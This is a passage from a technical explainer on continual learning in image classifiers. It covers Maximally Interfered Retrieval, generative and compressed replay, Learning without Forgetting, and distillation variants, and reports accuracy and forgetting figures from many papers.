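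Suppose the real step adds up the gradients of $x$, a and c. The loss on a then rises by 0.16 instead of 0.55, and the loss on c by 0.12 instead of 0.43. But the model learns the new example $x$ more slowly, and its loss falls from 1.31 to 0.93 instead of to 0.49, as it would with the virtual update. If the model replayed only d, the loss on a would rise by 1.09, about twice as much as with no replay, because $x$ and d move the weights in similar directions.

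MIR's selection rule uses only the change in loss, which some later descriptions get wrong. Shaheen, Hanif and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems*, write that the most interfered samples have identical feature representations but different labels. The 2019 paper gives a similar description, but only as an intuition about which examples are most interfered with. In the table, example a fits this intuition because it resembles $x$ and has the other label. Example c does not fit, since it has the same label as $x$ and points in nearly the opposite direction, but MIR still selects it.

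*A Benchmark and Empirical Analysis for Replay Strategies in Continual Learning* (2022) correctly defines the score as the loss after the virtual update minus the loss before it. *Balanced Gradient Sample Retrieval for Enhanced Knowledge Retention in Proxy-based Continual Learning* (2024) gives the same definition and also defines an opposite rule, inverse-MIR, which picks the examples whose loss would fall most. In the table, inverse-MIR would pick d first.

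### The 2019 experiments with stored images

Aljundi and colleagues compared MIR with random experience replay (ER) in the online setting, without task numbers at test time. Each training step used ten new images and ten replayed ones. On Split CIFAR-10, with 9,750 training images per task and one step per batch, they measured these averages over 15 runs, in per cent for accuracy and points for forgetting:

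| Stored images per class | ER accuracy | MIR accuracy | ER forgetting | MIR forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.5 | 29.8 | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| 50 | 33.1 | 40.0 | 35.4 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 41.3 | 47.6 | 23.3 | 17.4 |

Fine-tuning reached 18.4%, and a network that saw the same images once in shuffled order reached 60.8%. With 100 images per class, MIR closed about a third of the gap between ER and shuffled training. When ER took five steps on each batch, it reached 42.4%, still well below MIR with a single step, so extra training does not explain MIR's lead.

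The gain on Split MNIST was similar. With 1,000 training images per task and 50 stored per class, MIR raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.6% and reduced forgetting from 15.0 to 7.0 points. GEM, which uses stored examples to constrain each step, reached 86.3% here, close to MIR, but only 17.5% on Split CIFAR-10 with 100 images per class. On Permuted MNIST, MIR's gain was much smaller, from 78.9% to 80.1%, and forgetting did not improve.

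Results differed on Split MiniImageNet with 100 stored images per class. ER reached only 17% accuracy with one step per batch, so the researchers allowed three. MIR then reduced forgetting from 23.5 to 18.0 points, but its accuracy was 25.2%, close to ER's 24.7%. Lower forgetting with similar final accuracy means that the model learned the tasks less well in the first place. By the formulas given earlier for average accuracy and forgetting, the best accuracy on each task averaged about 47% under ER and 42% under MIR. On Split CIFAR-10 with 100 images per class, the same calculation gives 60% for ER and 62% for MIR, so the reduction in forgetting there did not come from learning less.

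These experiments compared MIR mainly with other replay methods. They did not test LwF, and they left out weight penalties such as EWC because earlier studies had found that these worked poorly online. Later tests have found smaller gains for MIR. Jin, Sadhu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Editing of Memory Examples for Online Task-free Continual Learning*, repeated the Split CIFAR-10 comparison with 500 stored images. ER scored 33.3%, almost the same as in 2019, but MIR scored only 34.4%.

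### Generating harmful cases instead of storing them

Generative replay needs no buffer of real images, which can help when storage is limited or the images are private. It trains a second network, the generator, to produce images like those from earlier tasks, and mixes them into the classifier's training data. Shin and colleagues introduced this approach for deep networks in 2017, with a method that generates images at random.

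The generative version of MIR searches for images on which the next training step would make the model perform worse. Its generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE). An encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers called a latent vector, and a decoder turns a latent vector back into an image. Small changes to the vector produce small changes in the image, so the method can search by adjusting the vector with gradient steps.

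A generated image has no true label, so the method can't compute the ordinary loss. It uses the predictions of an older copy of the classifier, saved before the current task. Let $y_{\text{old}}$ be the class probabilities from this copy and $y_v$ those from the classifier after the virtual update. The search looks for a set $Z$ of latent vectors that solves

$$\max_{Z}\ \sum_{z\in Z}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(y_{\text{old}}\,\|\,y_v) - \alpha H(y_{\text{old}})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z_i-z_j\|^2>\epsilon \ \text{ for } i\neq j.$$

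The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and is zero when they are the same. If the old classifier gives an image a 90% chance of being a 4 and a 10% chance of being a 9, and the virtual update changes both to 50%, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37$.

The entropy $H$ is high when the old classifier is unsure. The method subtracts it, with a weight $\alpha$, to steer the search away from the blurred mixtures of several digits that VAEs often produce. The condition on distances keeps the latent vectors apart so that the images differ. In practice, the method turns this condition into a penalty.

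The search starts from the latent vectors of the new images and takes only a few gradient steps, so it tends to find old-class images that resemble the new ones, such as a 4 or a 7 that looks like a 9. A second search uses the predicted increase in the VAE's own loss to find images to replay for the VAE, which would otherwise forget how to produce earlier digits.

In the 2019 tests on Split MNIST, this method reached 82.1% accuracy and random generative replay reached 79.3%. On Permuted MNIST, the figures were 80.4% and 79.7%. Aljundi and colleagues noted that 80.4% was the best result in that comparison, but MIR with real images reached 80.1% with 50 images per class and 82.3% with 100.

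They also removed one component at a time on Split MNIST:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 83.0 |
| No search for the VAE's replay images | 82.7 |
| No search for the classifier's replay images | 81.7 |
| No KL divergence term | 80.7 |
| No diversity term | 80.7 |
| No entropy term | 78.3 |
| Random generative replay | 80.0 |

Without the entropy term, the search did worse than random generation. A likely reason is that an unclear image can change the classifier's prediction a lot while teaching it little about any old class. The smaller differences are hard to interpret because the full method's own score varied between experiments, from 82.1% in the main one to 83.0% here.

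Generative replay did not work on CIFAR-10 with the generators of the time. *GUIDE* (Cywiński, Deja and colleagues, 2024) instead uses diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The method generates an image of an old class and, at each step, uses the current classifier to push the image towards one of the new classes. Because the diffusion model was not trained on the new classes, the image still shows the old class but takes on some features of the new one. For example, pushing an image of a fish towards "snowmobile" can give it a snowy background.

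GUIDE has no virtual update, but like MIR it aims for old examples that current training puts at risk. Cywiński and colleagues trained for several passes over each task and averaged three runs, with these final accuracies in per cent:

| | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | ImageNet100, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 19.0 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| Random replay from a VAE | 28.2 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
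| Random replay from a diffusion model | 59.0 | 15.9 | 23.9 |
| GUIDE | 64.5 | 26.1 | 39.1 |
| Replay of all real old data | 86.4 | 64.2 | 50.6 |

The better generator accounted for most of the difference on CIFAR-10, while the choice of images mattered more on CIFAR-100. The researchers also tried pushing images away from their own class, which makes them hard for the current classifier. This reached 57.7% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than random generation. As in the worked example, a difficult old example is not necessarily one whose loss will rise when the model trains on the new data.

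Even GUIDE performed far worse on CIFAR-100 than replaying all the real data, partly because generators forget too. According to Cywiński and colleagues, a diffusion model that forgets produces less varied images. Doan et al. (2023), in *Class-Prototype Conditional Diffusion Model with Gradient Projection for Continual Learning*, note that image quality declines over successive tasks with all the common types of generator. The problem is harder in the online setting, where the generator sees each image only once.

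### Storing compressed images

For CIFAR-10, Aljundi and colleagues combined the two approaches by storing compressed versions of real images. An ordinary autoencoder reduces each image from 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers to 4 × 4 × 20 = 320. MIR then searches the latent space for the points that the virtual update would harm most, and replays the stored images whose compressed versions lie nearest to them. This avoids replaying unrealistic images, because every replayed image comes from a real one.

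The ratio of 9.6 is based on the number of values stored, not bytes. If each pixel value takes one byte and each latent value takes four, the ratio in bytes is only 2.4.

At first, this method had low accuracy. During training, all the images from the current task were real photographs and all the images from old tasks were autoencoder reconstructions, which look slightly different. The classifier could use this difference as a shortcut, learning that any real photograph belongs to one of the newest classes. The test images were also real photographs, so it tended to assign them to the newest classes.

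The solution was to pass the new images through the autoencoder as well, so that the classifier never trained on real photographs. Doing the same with the test images gave a further small gain. The same problem can affect generative replay whenever the generated images look different from real ones.

Accuracy rose as the buffer grew from 1,000 to 5,000 to 10,000 compressed images. Choosing images with MIR gave almost the same accuracy as choosing them at random, but much less forgetting. Both methods did worse than replay with real images. The autoencoder also made five passes over each task's data before the classifier trained on it, so this version was not fully online.

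### What a one-step loss increase can miss

MIR predicts how much a single step on the new batch alone would raise each image's loss, but forgetting usually builds up over many steps. An image whose loss rises by 0.01 at every step may never rank among those with the largest predicted rise, even though its loss will have risen by 1 after 100 steps. The second score, $s_2$, partly corrects for this by measuring the rise from the image's lowest recorded loss.

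The prediction can also be wrong because the virtual update may differ from the real one. Many networks now train with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's change according to its recent gradients, so its steps can differ in direction from plain gradient steps. In *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026), a study of heart-ultrasound images, the MIR baseline used a plain gradient step for the virtual update and Adam for the real one, so it ranked examples by the harm from a step that the model would not take. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this mismatch in the code-generation tests in *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* by using AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the virtual update.

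Another difficulty is that MIR measures harm only to stored examples, while the aim is to protect all the old data. Experiments by Jin and colleagues in 2020 give some idea of how well the two agree. Their method, GMED, slightly changes the pixels of stored images so that the next step would raise their loss more, which makes them more useful for replay. They compared the direction of these changes with the best direction they could compute from all the earlier training data. The cosine similarity averaged 0.52 on Split MNIST but only 0.035 on Rotated MNIST; random changes would give 0. The one-step loss increase was therefore a fairly good guide on Split MNIST but nearly useless on Rotated MNIST.

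Editing still raised MIR's accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 from 34.4% to 36.2%. Jin and colleagues chose at random which images to edit, because editing the ones MIR retrieves could make the most harmed images ever more vulnerable, so that MIR would keep choosing them.

#### Wrong labels

Incorrect labels in the buffer can make an improvement look like harm. Suppose a in the worked example is mislabelled and its correct label is 0. The update on $x$ then makes the model more accurate on a, but the loss against the stored label rises by 0.55. MIR therefore ranks a first and trains the model towards the wrong label again.

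Sun and colleagues compared MIR with random replay (ER) on Split CIFAR-100, storing 2,000 images and replacing some of the training labels with random wrong ones. With correct labels, ER reached 19.6% accuracy and MIR 19.8%. With 40% of labels wrong, both reached 10.2%, and with 60% wrong, ER reached 5.1% and MIR 6.2%. MIR did no worse than ER, but this version drew examples with probability proportional to their loss increase. The original always takes the examples with the largest increases, so wrong labels might affect it more.

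SPHERE averages each example's loss change with those of stored examples that have similar features. If the loss on one image rises by 0.6 while the losses on two equally weighted neighbours stay the same, the image's average is 0.2. Three similar images whose losses all rise by 0.3 each have an average of 0.3, so they rank higher.

Adding SPHERE to ER raised accuracy to 12.2% with 40% of labels wrong and to 8.0% with 60% wrong. The averaging works best when errors are scattered. If most photos of one kind of bird had the same wrong label, most of the neighbours would have it too, and the error would remain. Averaging can also lower accuracy when the labels are correct, as on the TinyImageNet dataset, where ER's accuracy fell from 16.3% to 15.3%.

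#### Small buffers and missing classes

A small buffer leaves MIR with few examples to choose from. With 20 images per class in the 2019 tests, it gained only 2.3 points on Split CIFAR-10 and nothing on Permuted MNIST, where forgetting rose from 5.6 to 6.5 points. Replaying more images per step does not make up for a small buffer. When Jin and colleagues added extra batches of replay to MIR on Split CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 34.4% to 33.8% with one extra batch and to 32.4% with two. They suggest that buffer size, not the amount of replay, limited accuracy.

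Always replaying the highest-scoring examples may be especially risky when few examples are stored. In a 2026 text-classification test with 300 stored examples, Sun and colleagues measured 62.1% for replaying the highest-scoring examples, 66.1% for random replay and 67.5% for drawing examples with probability proportional to their scores. Results varied widely between runs, and the worst run with random replay was far below the worst run with the highest-scoring examples. The test used the entire buffer as candidates, so it lacked the variety that selecting candidates at random provides.

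MIR can also leave most classes out of a replay batch, because the images harmed most by a new batch often come from a few similar classes. In *Beyond Class Marginals*, Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye (2026) tested MIR inside ER-ACE, a method that excludes absent old classes from the loss on new images. With 32 replayed images per step, MIR's batches covered 7.4 classes on average, against 21.7 for random retrieval. Accuracy was also lower than with random retrieval, by 16.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.2 points on TinyImageNet.

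ER-ACE is probably more sensitive to missing classes than ordinary replay, because in ER-ACE only replayed images directly affect the score of an old class that is absent from the new batch. Dai and colleagues caution that their test doesn't prove missing classes caused the loss, because MIR also changes which images of each class the model sees. In the same test, drawing the classes evenly gained 1.9 points over random retrieval on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on TinyImageNet.

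## How Learning without Forgetting preserves old outputs

Unlike MIR, which replays stored or generated images of old classes, Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses only images from the new task. Before training starts, it records the probabilities that the old model gives the old classes on each new image. The network then learns the new labels while keeping its outputs for the old classes close to the recorded ones. For example, if the old classes are "bird" and "dog" and the old model gives "bird" a probability of 70% on a photo of a ship, the updated model should still give it about 70%, even though the photo shows neither animal.

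Li and Hoiem (2016) designed Learning without Forgetting for people who want to add abilities to a trained image classifier but no longer have its training data, which may be private, unrecorded or too large to handle. The results below come from the extended 2017 version of their paper.

### The training procedure

The network has three groups of weights. The shared weights $\theta_s$ compute features from the image, the old output layer $\theta_o$ turns these features into scores for the old classes, and a new output layer $\theta_n$ does the same for the new classes. LwF adds a task in four steps:

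1. Run every new image through the original network and record its probabilities for the old classes.
2. Add the new output layer, with random weights.
3. Freeze $\theta_s$ and $\theta_o$, and train only $\theta_n$ until it converges. This is the warm-up.
4. Train all three groups of weights together.

The loss in step 4 is

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{old}} + R.$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the usual classification loss on the new labels, $L_{\text{old}}$ is a distillation loss that measures how far the old-class outputs have moved from the recorded ones, and $R$ is a mild penalty on large weights. A larger $\lambda_o$ better preserves performance on the old task but reduces performance on the new one. Li and Hoiem set it to 1 in most experiments. If there are several old tasks, LwF sums a separate distillation loss for each.

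For the old tasks, Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains on the new images, using the old model's outputs for them as targets. Joint training would instead use the old images with their true labels.

### The distillation loss and its temperature

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In LwF the teacher is the old model and the student is the same network as it learns the new task. Let $y_i$ be the teacher's probability for old class $i$ on a new image, and $\hat y_i$ the student's. The loss is the cross-entropy between softened versions of the two:

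$$L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_i y_i' \log \hat y_i', \qquad y_i' = \frac{y_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j y_j^{1/T}}, \qquad \hat y_i' = \frac{\hat y_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j \hat y_j^{1/T}}.$$

(The paper also writes this loss as $-H$, which would have the wrong sign if $H$ is the usual cross-entropy.) $T$ is the temperature. Raising probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them is the same as dividing the scores by $T$ before the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. Li and Hoiem chose $T = 2$ after trying several values on held-out data.

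Suppose the student has drifted from the teacher on an image with three old classes:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Teacher, softened with $T=2$ | 0.703 | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| Student | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Student, softened with $T=2$ | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 |

The loss is 0.893. Even a perfect match would give 0.775, so only the remaining 0.118 comes from drift, and it equals the KL divergence between the two softened distributions.

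The derivative with respect to the student's score for class $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{old}}}{\partial \hat s_i} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\hat y_i' - y_i'\right),$$

which gives −0.115, 0.056 and 0.059 for the three classes. A training step therefore raises the score of A and lowers the scores of B and C by similar amounts. Without softening, the derivatives would be −0.30, 0.21 and 0.09, and the step would lower B more than twice as much as C. The higher temperature gives small probabilities more influence. These carry information about how the old model relates the classes, for instance that a photo of a dog looks more like a wolf than a car.

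Softening the outputs also makes the derivatives of the loss smaller, so some later methods multiply the loss by $T^2$. One example is *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), which uses an LwF-type loss to retain some old classes in a model that must delete others on request.

The exact form of the loss matters little. Li and Hoiem compared distillation at $T=2$ with ordinary cross-entropy and with absolute and squared differences, and distillation did only slightly better.

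At the start of step 4, the student's old outputs still equal the recorded ones, so the distillation loss has a gradient of zero, apart from random effects in training. The first update to the shared weights therefore depends almost entirely on the new task. Distillation can't prevent this change, but it pulls the old outputs back towards the recorded ones once they have moved.

### Why new images can stand in for old ones

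Accuracy on the old task depends only on the network's outputs for old images. *OPDArena* (2026) similarly found that language models forgot more when their outputs on the old tasks changed more. LwF controls outputs only on new images, so it works to the extent that this also preserves outputs on old images.

Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*, explain why images from a new task might help preserve old outputs. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel combinations, so the new images may roughly sample the region where the old ones lie. How well this works depends on how similar the new and old images are.

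A very small network can show how Learning without Forgetting succeeds and how it fails. The network has one shared feature, $h = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$, and a score for the old task, $s = uh$. A positive score means "bird" and a negative one means "dog". After training on the first task, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $u$ are all 1, so the score is $x_1 + x_2$.

Suppose every new image has $x_2 = 0$. Learning the new task doubles $a_1$, and the distillation loss then halves $u$ to restore the old task's scores on these images. The old task's score is now $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which is the same as before on every new image and leaves the distillation loss no drift to correct. But the score of an old bird image with $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1.5$ has fallen from 0.5 to −0.25, so the network now misclassifies the bird as a dog.

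If the new images varied in both $x_1$ and $x_2$, the distillation loss would penalise this change. The old score could then match on all of them only if $ua_1$ and $ua_2$ both stayed at 1, which would preserve the score on every image, including old ones. So the new images must vary in the features that the old task uses, but they don't have to show old classes. Real networks are not linear, so matching outputs on one set of images gives less protection to very different images.

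### The original experiments

Li and Hoiem started with networks that other researchers had trained on either ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 object classes, or Places365, which has about 1.6 million images of 365 types of scene. They then added a task with only 5,000 to 6,000 images of everyday objects (VOC), bird species (CUB) or indoor scenes (Scenes). They also tried MNIST, expecting LwF to do badly because handwritten digits have little in common with photographs. Most tests used AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and some used VGG, which has more layers. Each task kept its own output layer, so the tests were task-incremental.

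The paper gives the results of other methods as differences from LwF. Converted to accuracies in per cent, with the old task first and the new task second, some of them are:

| | Shared weights frozen | Fine-tuning | LwF | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then CUB (AlexNet) | 57.0 / 52.5 | 50.9 / 57.0 | 54.7 / 57.7 | 55.3 / 56.6 |
| ImageNet, then CUB (VGG) | 68.8 / 63.9 | 50.7 / 73.1 | 60.6 / 72.5 | 68.6 / 75.0 |
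| ImageNet, then Scenes (AlexNet) | 57.1 / 61.2 | 53.9 / 63.7 | 55.9 / 64.5 | 56.4 / 63.9 |
| Places365, then CUB (AlexNet) | 51.7 / 22.5 | 43.3 / 35.8 | 47.9 / 34.8 | 50.2 / 36.3 |
| ImageNet, then MNIST (AlexNet) | 57.1 / 98.5 | 47.0 / 99.3 | 49.8 / 99.3 | 57.0 / 99.3 |

Freezing the shared weights leaves accuracy on the old task unchanged, so the first column also shows each network's starting accuracy. On AlexNet, ImageNet accuracy fell 6.1 points after learning CUB with fine-tuning and 2.3 points with LwF. On VGG, it fell 18.1 points with fine-tuning, 8.2 with LwF and only 0.2 with joint training. The paper's summary that LwF performs similarly to joint training fits the AlexNet results, but on VGG, LwF was 8 points behind on the old task.

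LwF prevented over half of the old-task accuracy loss caused by fine-tuning when the new task was CUB, but only 2.8 of the 10.1 points lost when it was MNIST. Joint training with MNIST lost almost no old-task accuracy, so the network had enough capacity for both tasks. LwF did poorly with MNIST because images of digits gave too little information about how the network should respond to photographs.

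On the new task, LwF also did better than fine-tuning in four of the seven AlexNet comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. Li and Hoiem had not expected this and suggest that preserving old outputs acts as a regulariser. The differences are small, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

#### The effect of the warm-up

The new output layer starts with random weights, so its first gradients carry little information about which features the new task needs. Without a warm-up, these gradients immediately change the shared weights. When Li and Hoiem skipped the warm-up before training on CUB, fine-tuning's ImageNet accuracy fell from 50.9% to 42.5%. LwF's fell only from 54.7% to 53.5%, because the distillation loss counteracted most of the damage. Both methods learned the new task better without the warm-up, and LwF's accuracy on CUB rose from 57.7% to 59.9%.

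LwF beat fine-tuning on the old task by 3.8 points with the warm-up and 11 without it, so omitting the warm-up from a comparison makes LwF look much better. In 2016, Furlanello and colleagues, who had independently developed an almost identical method, saw much larger losses from fine-tuning than Li and Hoiem did and concluded that old data is necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the difference mainly to the choice of tasks and partly to the warm-up.

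#### Simpler alternatives

Fine-tuning with the learning rate of the shared weights cut to a tenth protected the old task less well than LwF. On ImageNet followed by CUB, it reached 52.2% on the old task and 54.9% on the new one, below LwF on both. Penalising the distance of the shared weights from their original values gave results between those of fine-tuning and frozen weights. Li and Hoiem think many small changes in weights can still add up to a large change in outputs, which LwF penalises directly.

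"Learning without Forgetting" also reports tests with the CUB training set reduced to 30%, 10% and 3% of its size. LwF still outperformed fine-tuning on both tasks, though the differences tended to shrink with less data.

### When each model teaches the next

In a longer sequence, the model trained on task 2 becomes the teacher for task 3, and so on. It provides the target outputs for task 1 as well, including any errors that arose during task 2. Let $f_k(x)$ be the scores for the first task's classes on image $x$ after training on task $k$. By the triangle inequality, the total drift after $K$ tasks satisfies

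$$\|f_K(x) - f_1(x)\| \le \sum_{k=2}^{K}\|f_k(x) - f_{k-1}(x)\|.$$

If each new task changes a score by up to 0.3, ten new tasks could change it by up to 3. The actual drift may be smaller because some changes cancel out. But each stage compares the student only with the previous model, so the loss doesn't pull the outputs back towards those of the first model.

*Data-free Multistep Diffusion Distillation* (2026) uses the same inequality to justify keeping only the newest model as a reference. The bound is more reassuring there because that method keeps training on inputs from all earlier stages, which limits each term of the sum. LwF limits the terms only for images from the current task, so a term could be large on a bird photo from task 1 even if the distillation loss was close to zero.

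Li and Hoiem tested short sequences by splitting VOC and Scenes into three parts each. LwF forgot more slowly than fine-tuning, but its performance on the original task fell behind that of joint training as they added parts.

#### The 2021 defence of LwF

Many later papers used LwF as a weak baseline, and researchers widely believed that it could not handle long sequences. Oren and Wolf (2021), in *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning*, argued that the networks used in those comparisons were at fault. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and gave the model the task number at test time. In these results, negative backward transfer means forgetting:

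| | Average accuracy (%) | Backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LwF, AlexNet-like network with dropout | 28.1 | −52.9 |
| LwF, same network without dropout | 67.0 | −2.9 |
| LwF, wide ResNet | 71.2 | −2.9 |
| LwF, wide ResNet with data augmentation | 83.7 | −0.6 |
| Joint training, wide ResNet with data augmentation | 89.9 | +2.3 |

Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network at each training step, made by far the largest difference. Oren and Wolf think dropout weakens the student's regularisation because it randomly selects which weights the distillation loss affects, regardless of how important they are to old tasks. They also omitted the warm-up and the penalty on large weights.

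The wide ResNet, which has shortcut connections and many features per layer, improved results further. Extra depth did not help, as ordinary ResNets reached 67.2% with 20 layers and 66.0% with 62.

Data augmentation, in this case random shifts, flips and colour changes, exposes the model to more varied inputs. Oren and Wolf expected this to reduce the difference between tasks and so make distillation more effective. Forgetting nearly disappeared, which supports their explanation, but much of the gain in accuracy would have occurred without LwF, because joint training also improved, from 80.2% to 89.9%. The gap between the two methods therefore narrowed only from 9.0 to 6.2 points. On TinyImageNet with 40 tasks, LwF rose from 72.6% to 78.6%, but the gap widened slightly, from 7.7 to 8.1 points.

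With augmentation, LwF beat all the competing methods, though the study did not include replay. The best of these methods reached 78.2% on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks and 67.3% on the 40 TinyImageNet tasks. They ran on other networks because none worked well with the wide ResNet. Without augmentation, a method that learns a mask over the network for each task beat LwF on CIFAR-100, reaching 72.8% with an AlexNet-like network, even when LwF used the wide ResNet. The study shows that LwF can handle 40 tasks with little forgetting when the model knows the task number and all the images come from one dataset. Oren and Wolf note that the distillation loss no longer protects old tasks when the inputs are very dissimilar.

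### One output layer for all classes

*iCaRL* (2016) introduced a class-incremental version of LwF as a baseline, called LwF.MC, for multi-class. It uses one output layer for all classes and converts each score $s_i$ into a separate yes-or-no probability, $g_i = 1/(1+e^{-s_i})$, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. With $q_i$ as the old model's probability for class $i$, the loss on a new image with label $y$ is

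$$-\sum_{i\in\text{old}}\big[q_i\log g_i + (1-q_i)\log(1-g_i)\big]\;-\;\log g_y\;-\sum_{\substack{i\in\text{new}\\ i\neq y}}\log(1-g_i).$$

The derivative with respect to an old class's score is $g_i - q_i$. If the old model gives "bird" a probability $q_i$ of 0.1 on a photo of a ship, this loss lowers the "bird" score only if the current model's probability $g_i$ is above 0.1. The usual softmax loss would lower it on every ship photo.

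Recency bias remains because distillation protects the scores of old classes but doesn't train the scores of new classes on old images. The training data for ships and guitars contains no birds, so no example directly trains the network to give "ship" a low score on a bird. In the *iCaRL* experiments on CIFAR-100, LwF.MC predicted recent classes too often, as expected. LwF.MC still did better than fine-tuning in every test, and better than freezing the features after the first group of classes in all but one.

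Later tests confirmed that accuracy falls as the classes arrive in smaller groups. In *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (2019), LwF.MC averaged 52.6% on CIFAR-100 when the classes arrived in two groups, 39.7% with ten and 29.7% with twenty. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) found that LwF gave some protection on CIFAR-100 but learned little more after six or seven of the ten groups.

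*Learning without Isolation* (2025) helps separate the two possible causes, accumulated drift and confusion between tasks, because it tested LwF both with and without the task number. Its accuracies, in per cent, were:

| | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task number given | 74.6 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| Task number not given | 37.5 | 25.8 | 15.9 |

With 20 tasks, the model usually found the right class when it chose among the classes of one task, but rarely when it chose among the classes of all 20. If drift had destroyed the old knowledge, accuracy would have been low in both rows. The slight rise in the first row doesn't show that forgetting decreased, since each task has fewer classes when there are more tasks.

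#### Matching where the network looks

A network can keep the same output for an old class while relying on a different part of the image. Dhar, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning without Memorizing*, added a loss to prevent this. For each new image, their method takes the old class with the highest score and computes an attention map, which shows the regions that contribute most to that score. It does this for both teacher and student, and penalises the difference. The full loss is

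$$L = L_C + \beta L_D + \gamma L_{AD},$$

with the classification loss $L_C$, the LwF.MC distillation loss $L_D$ and the attention loss $L_{AD}$. (The paper prints only the first half of each old-class term in $L_D$, which on its own would always raise the old scores.)

Sodhani and colleagues give the intuition that the student has no more information about the old classes than the teacher, so it should use the same parts of the image as the teacher when scoring those classes.

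Dhar and colleagues reported that their method's final top-5 accuracy was more than 50 points above that of LwF.MC on 100 ImageNet classes in groups of ten. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores. Their method also beat LwF.MC on CIFAR-100 with groups of 10, 20 and 50 classes. It ended at 48.4% on the Caltech-101 object dataset, compared with 28.3% for fine-tuning, and at 34.5% on CUB, compared with 17.4%. The last two tests did not include LwF.MC, so they don't show how much of the gain came from attention.

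The attention loss works only in combination with the distillation loss. After 60 ImageNet classes, top-5 accuracy was 97.2% with both losses and 26.8% with the attention loss alone. Matching attention also doesn't supply the missing examples of old classes, so it can't directly teach the model to give new classes low scores on old images.

### Correcting the teacher

A frozen teacher can give misleading targets because it was not trained on images like those in the new task. *Adapt Your Teacher* (Szatkowski, Pyla and colleagues, 2023) traced part of this problem to batch normalisation, a common layer that subtracts a feature's average and divides by its spread. During training, the student uses the feature's average over the new images, while the frozen teacher still uses the average from the old images.

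Suppose a feature averages 0 on old images and 2 on new ones, with a spread of 1 on both. For a new image where the feature is 2, the teacher's normalisation layer outputs 2 and the student's outputs 0, even if all their weights are the same. The distillation loss penalises this difference as if the student had drifted, so training changes the student's weights, which can damage what the network has learned. The solution is to update the teacher's averages and spreads on the new images while keeping its weights fixed.

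On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, this raised final accuracy from 27.5% to 32.2%. Szatkowski and colleagues got similar gains by training the teacher on the new data. Most of these gains disappeared when they kept the averages and spreads fixed, so the normalisation was the main cause.

The benefit was larger when the tasks were short and varied. On 24 tasks of five classes each, drawn in turn from six datasets of birds, cars, flowers and other subjects, the correction raised accuracy averaged over the sequence from 32.2% to 44.0% with LwF's form of the loss. But in a test where the first task already contained half of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell slightly, from 54.7% to 53.9%, probably because the old averages matched the new images well enough. The correction doesn't apply to networks without batch normalisation, and the researchers say it may be unnecessary for methods that also store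 enough old images.

*HSI Image Enhancement Classification Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) instead masks part of the teacher's output during distillation to keep incorrect information about the new classes from reaching the student. The paper studies hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each pixel.

### Choosing better images for distillation

Another option is to use images that cover more of what the teacher has learned. Li and Hoiem suggested keeping a set of unlabelled images to represent old tasks. Deep Model Consolidation, which Sodhani and colleagues describe, also uses unlabelled images, taken from outside the tasks. It trains a separate model on the new classes, then trains a third model to reproduce the outputs of both the old model and the new one on these images. The final model therefore learns old and new classes from the same images, which should reduce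 the bias towards new classes.

The choice of images can change the result considerably. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) trained a student on a series of teachers, using the available training images alone or together with images from a related domain, from CUB or from MNIST. When the student also distilled from its own earlier version, average forgetting ranged from 2.2 to 8.3 points across these four choices. Low forgetting may again mean the student learned little.

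*Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own* (Kim and Baek, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a small network learns from a large pretrained one before any new classes arrive. With ordinary distillation on the initial classes of aircraft, the student came fairly close to its teacher on those classes but reached only about half the teacher's accuracy on classes that arrived later. As in LwF, the student matches the teacher mainly on the kinds of images used for distillation.

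Kim and Baek's method pastes one training image onto another and trains the student to match the teacher's response to the combination. It also changes the classifier and the loss. The full method reached an average accuracy of 76.6% on aircraft, 12.3 points above the next best method.

Even ideal images for distillation may leave a gap to joint training. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, divided the images of 100 ImageNet classes at random into four equal parts and trained on one part at a time. Every part contained the same classes and the same kinds of images, so the new images were as representative of the old ones as LwF could hope for. After the fourth part, the researchers froze the features and trained a new output layer on all the data, which removed any effect of recency bias:

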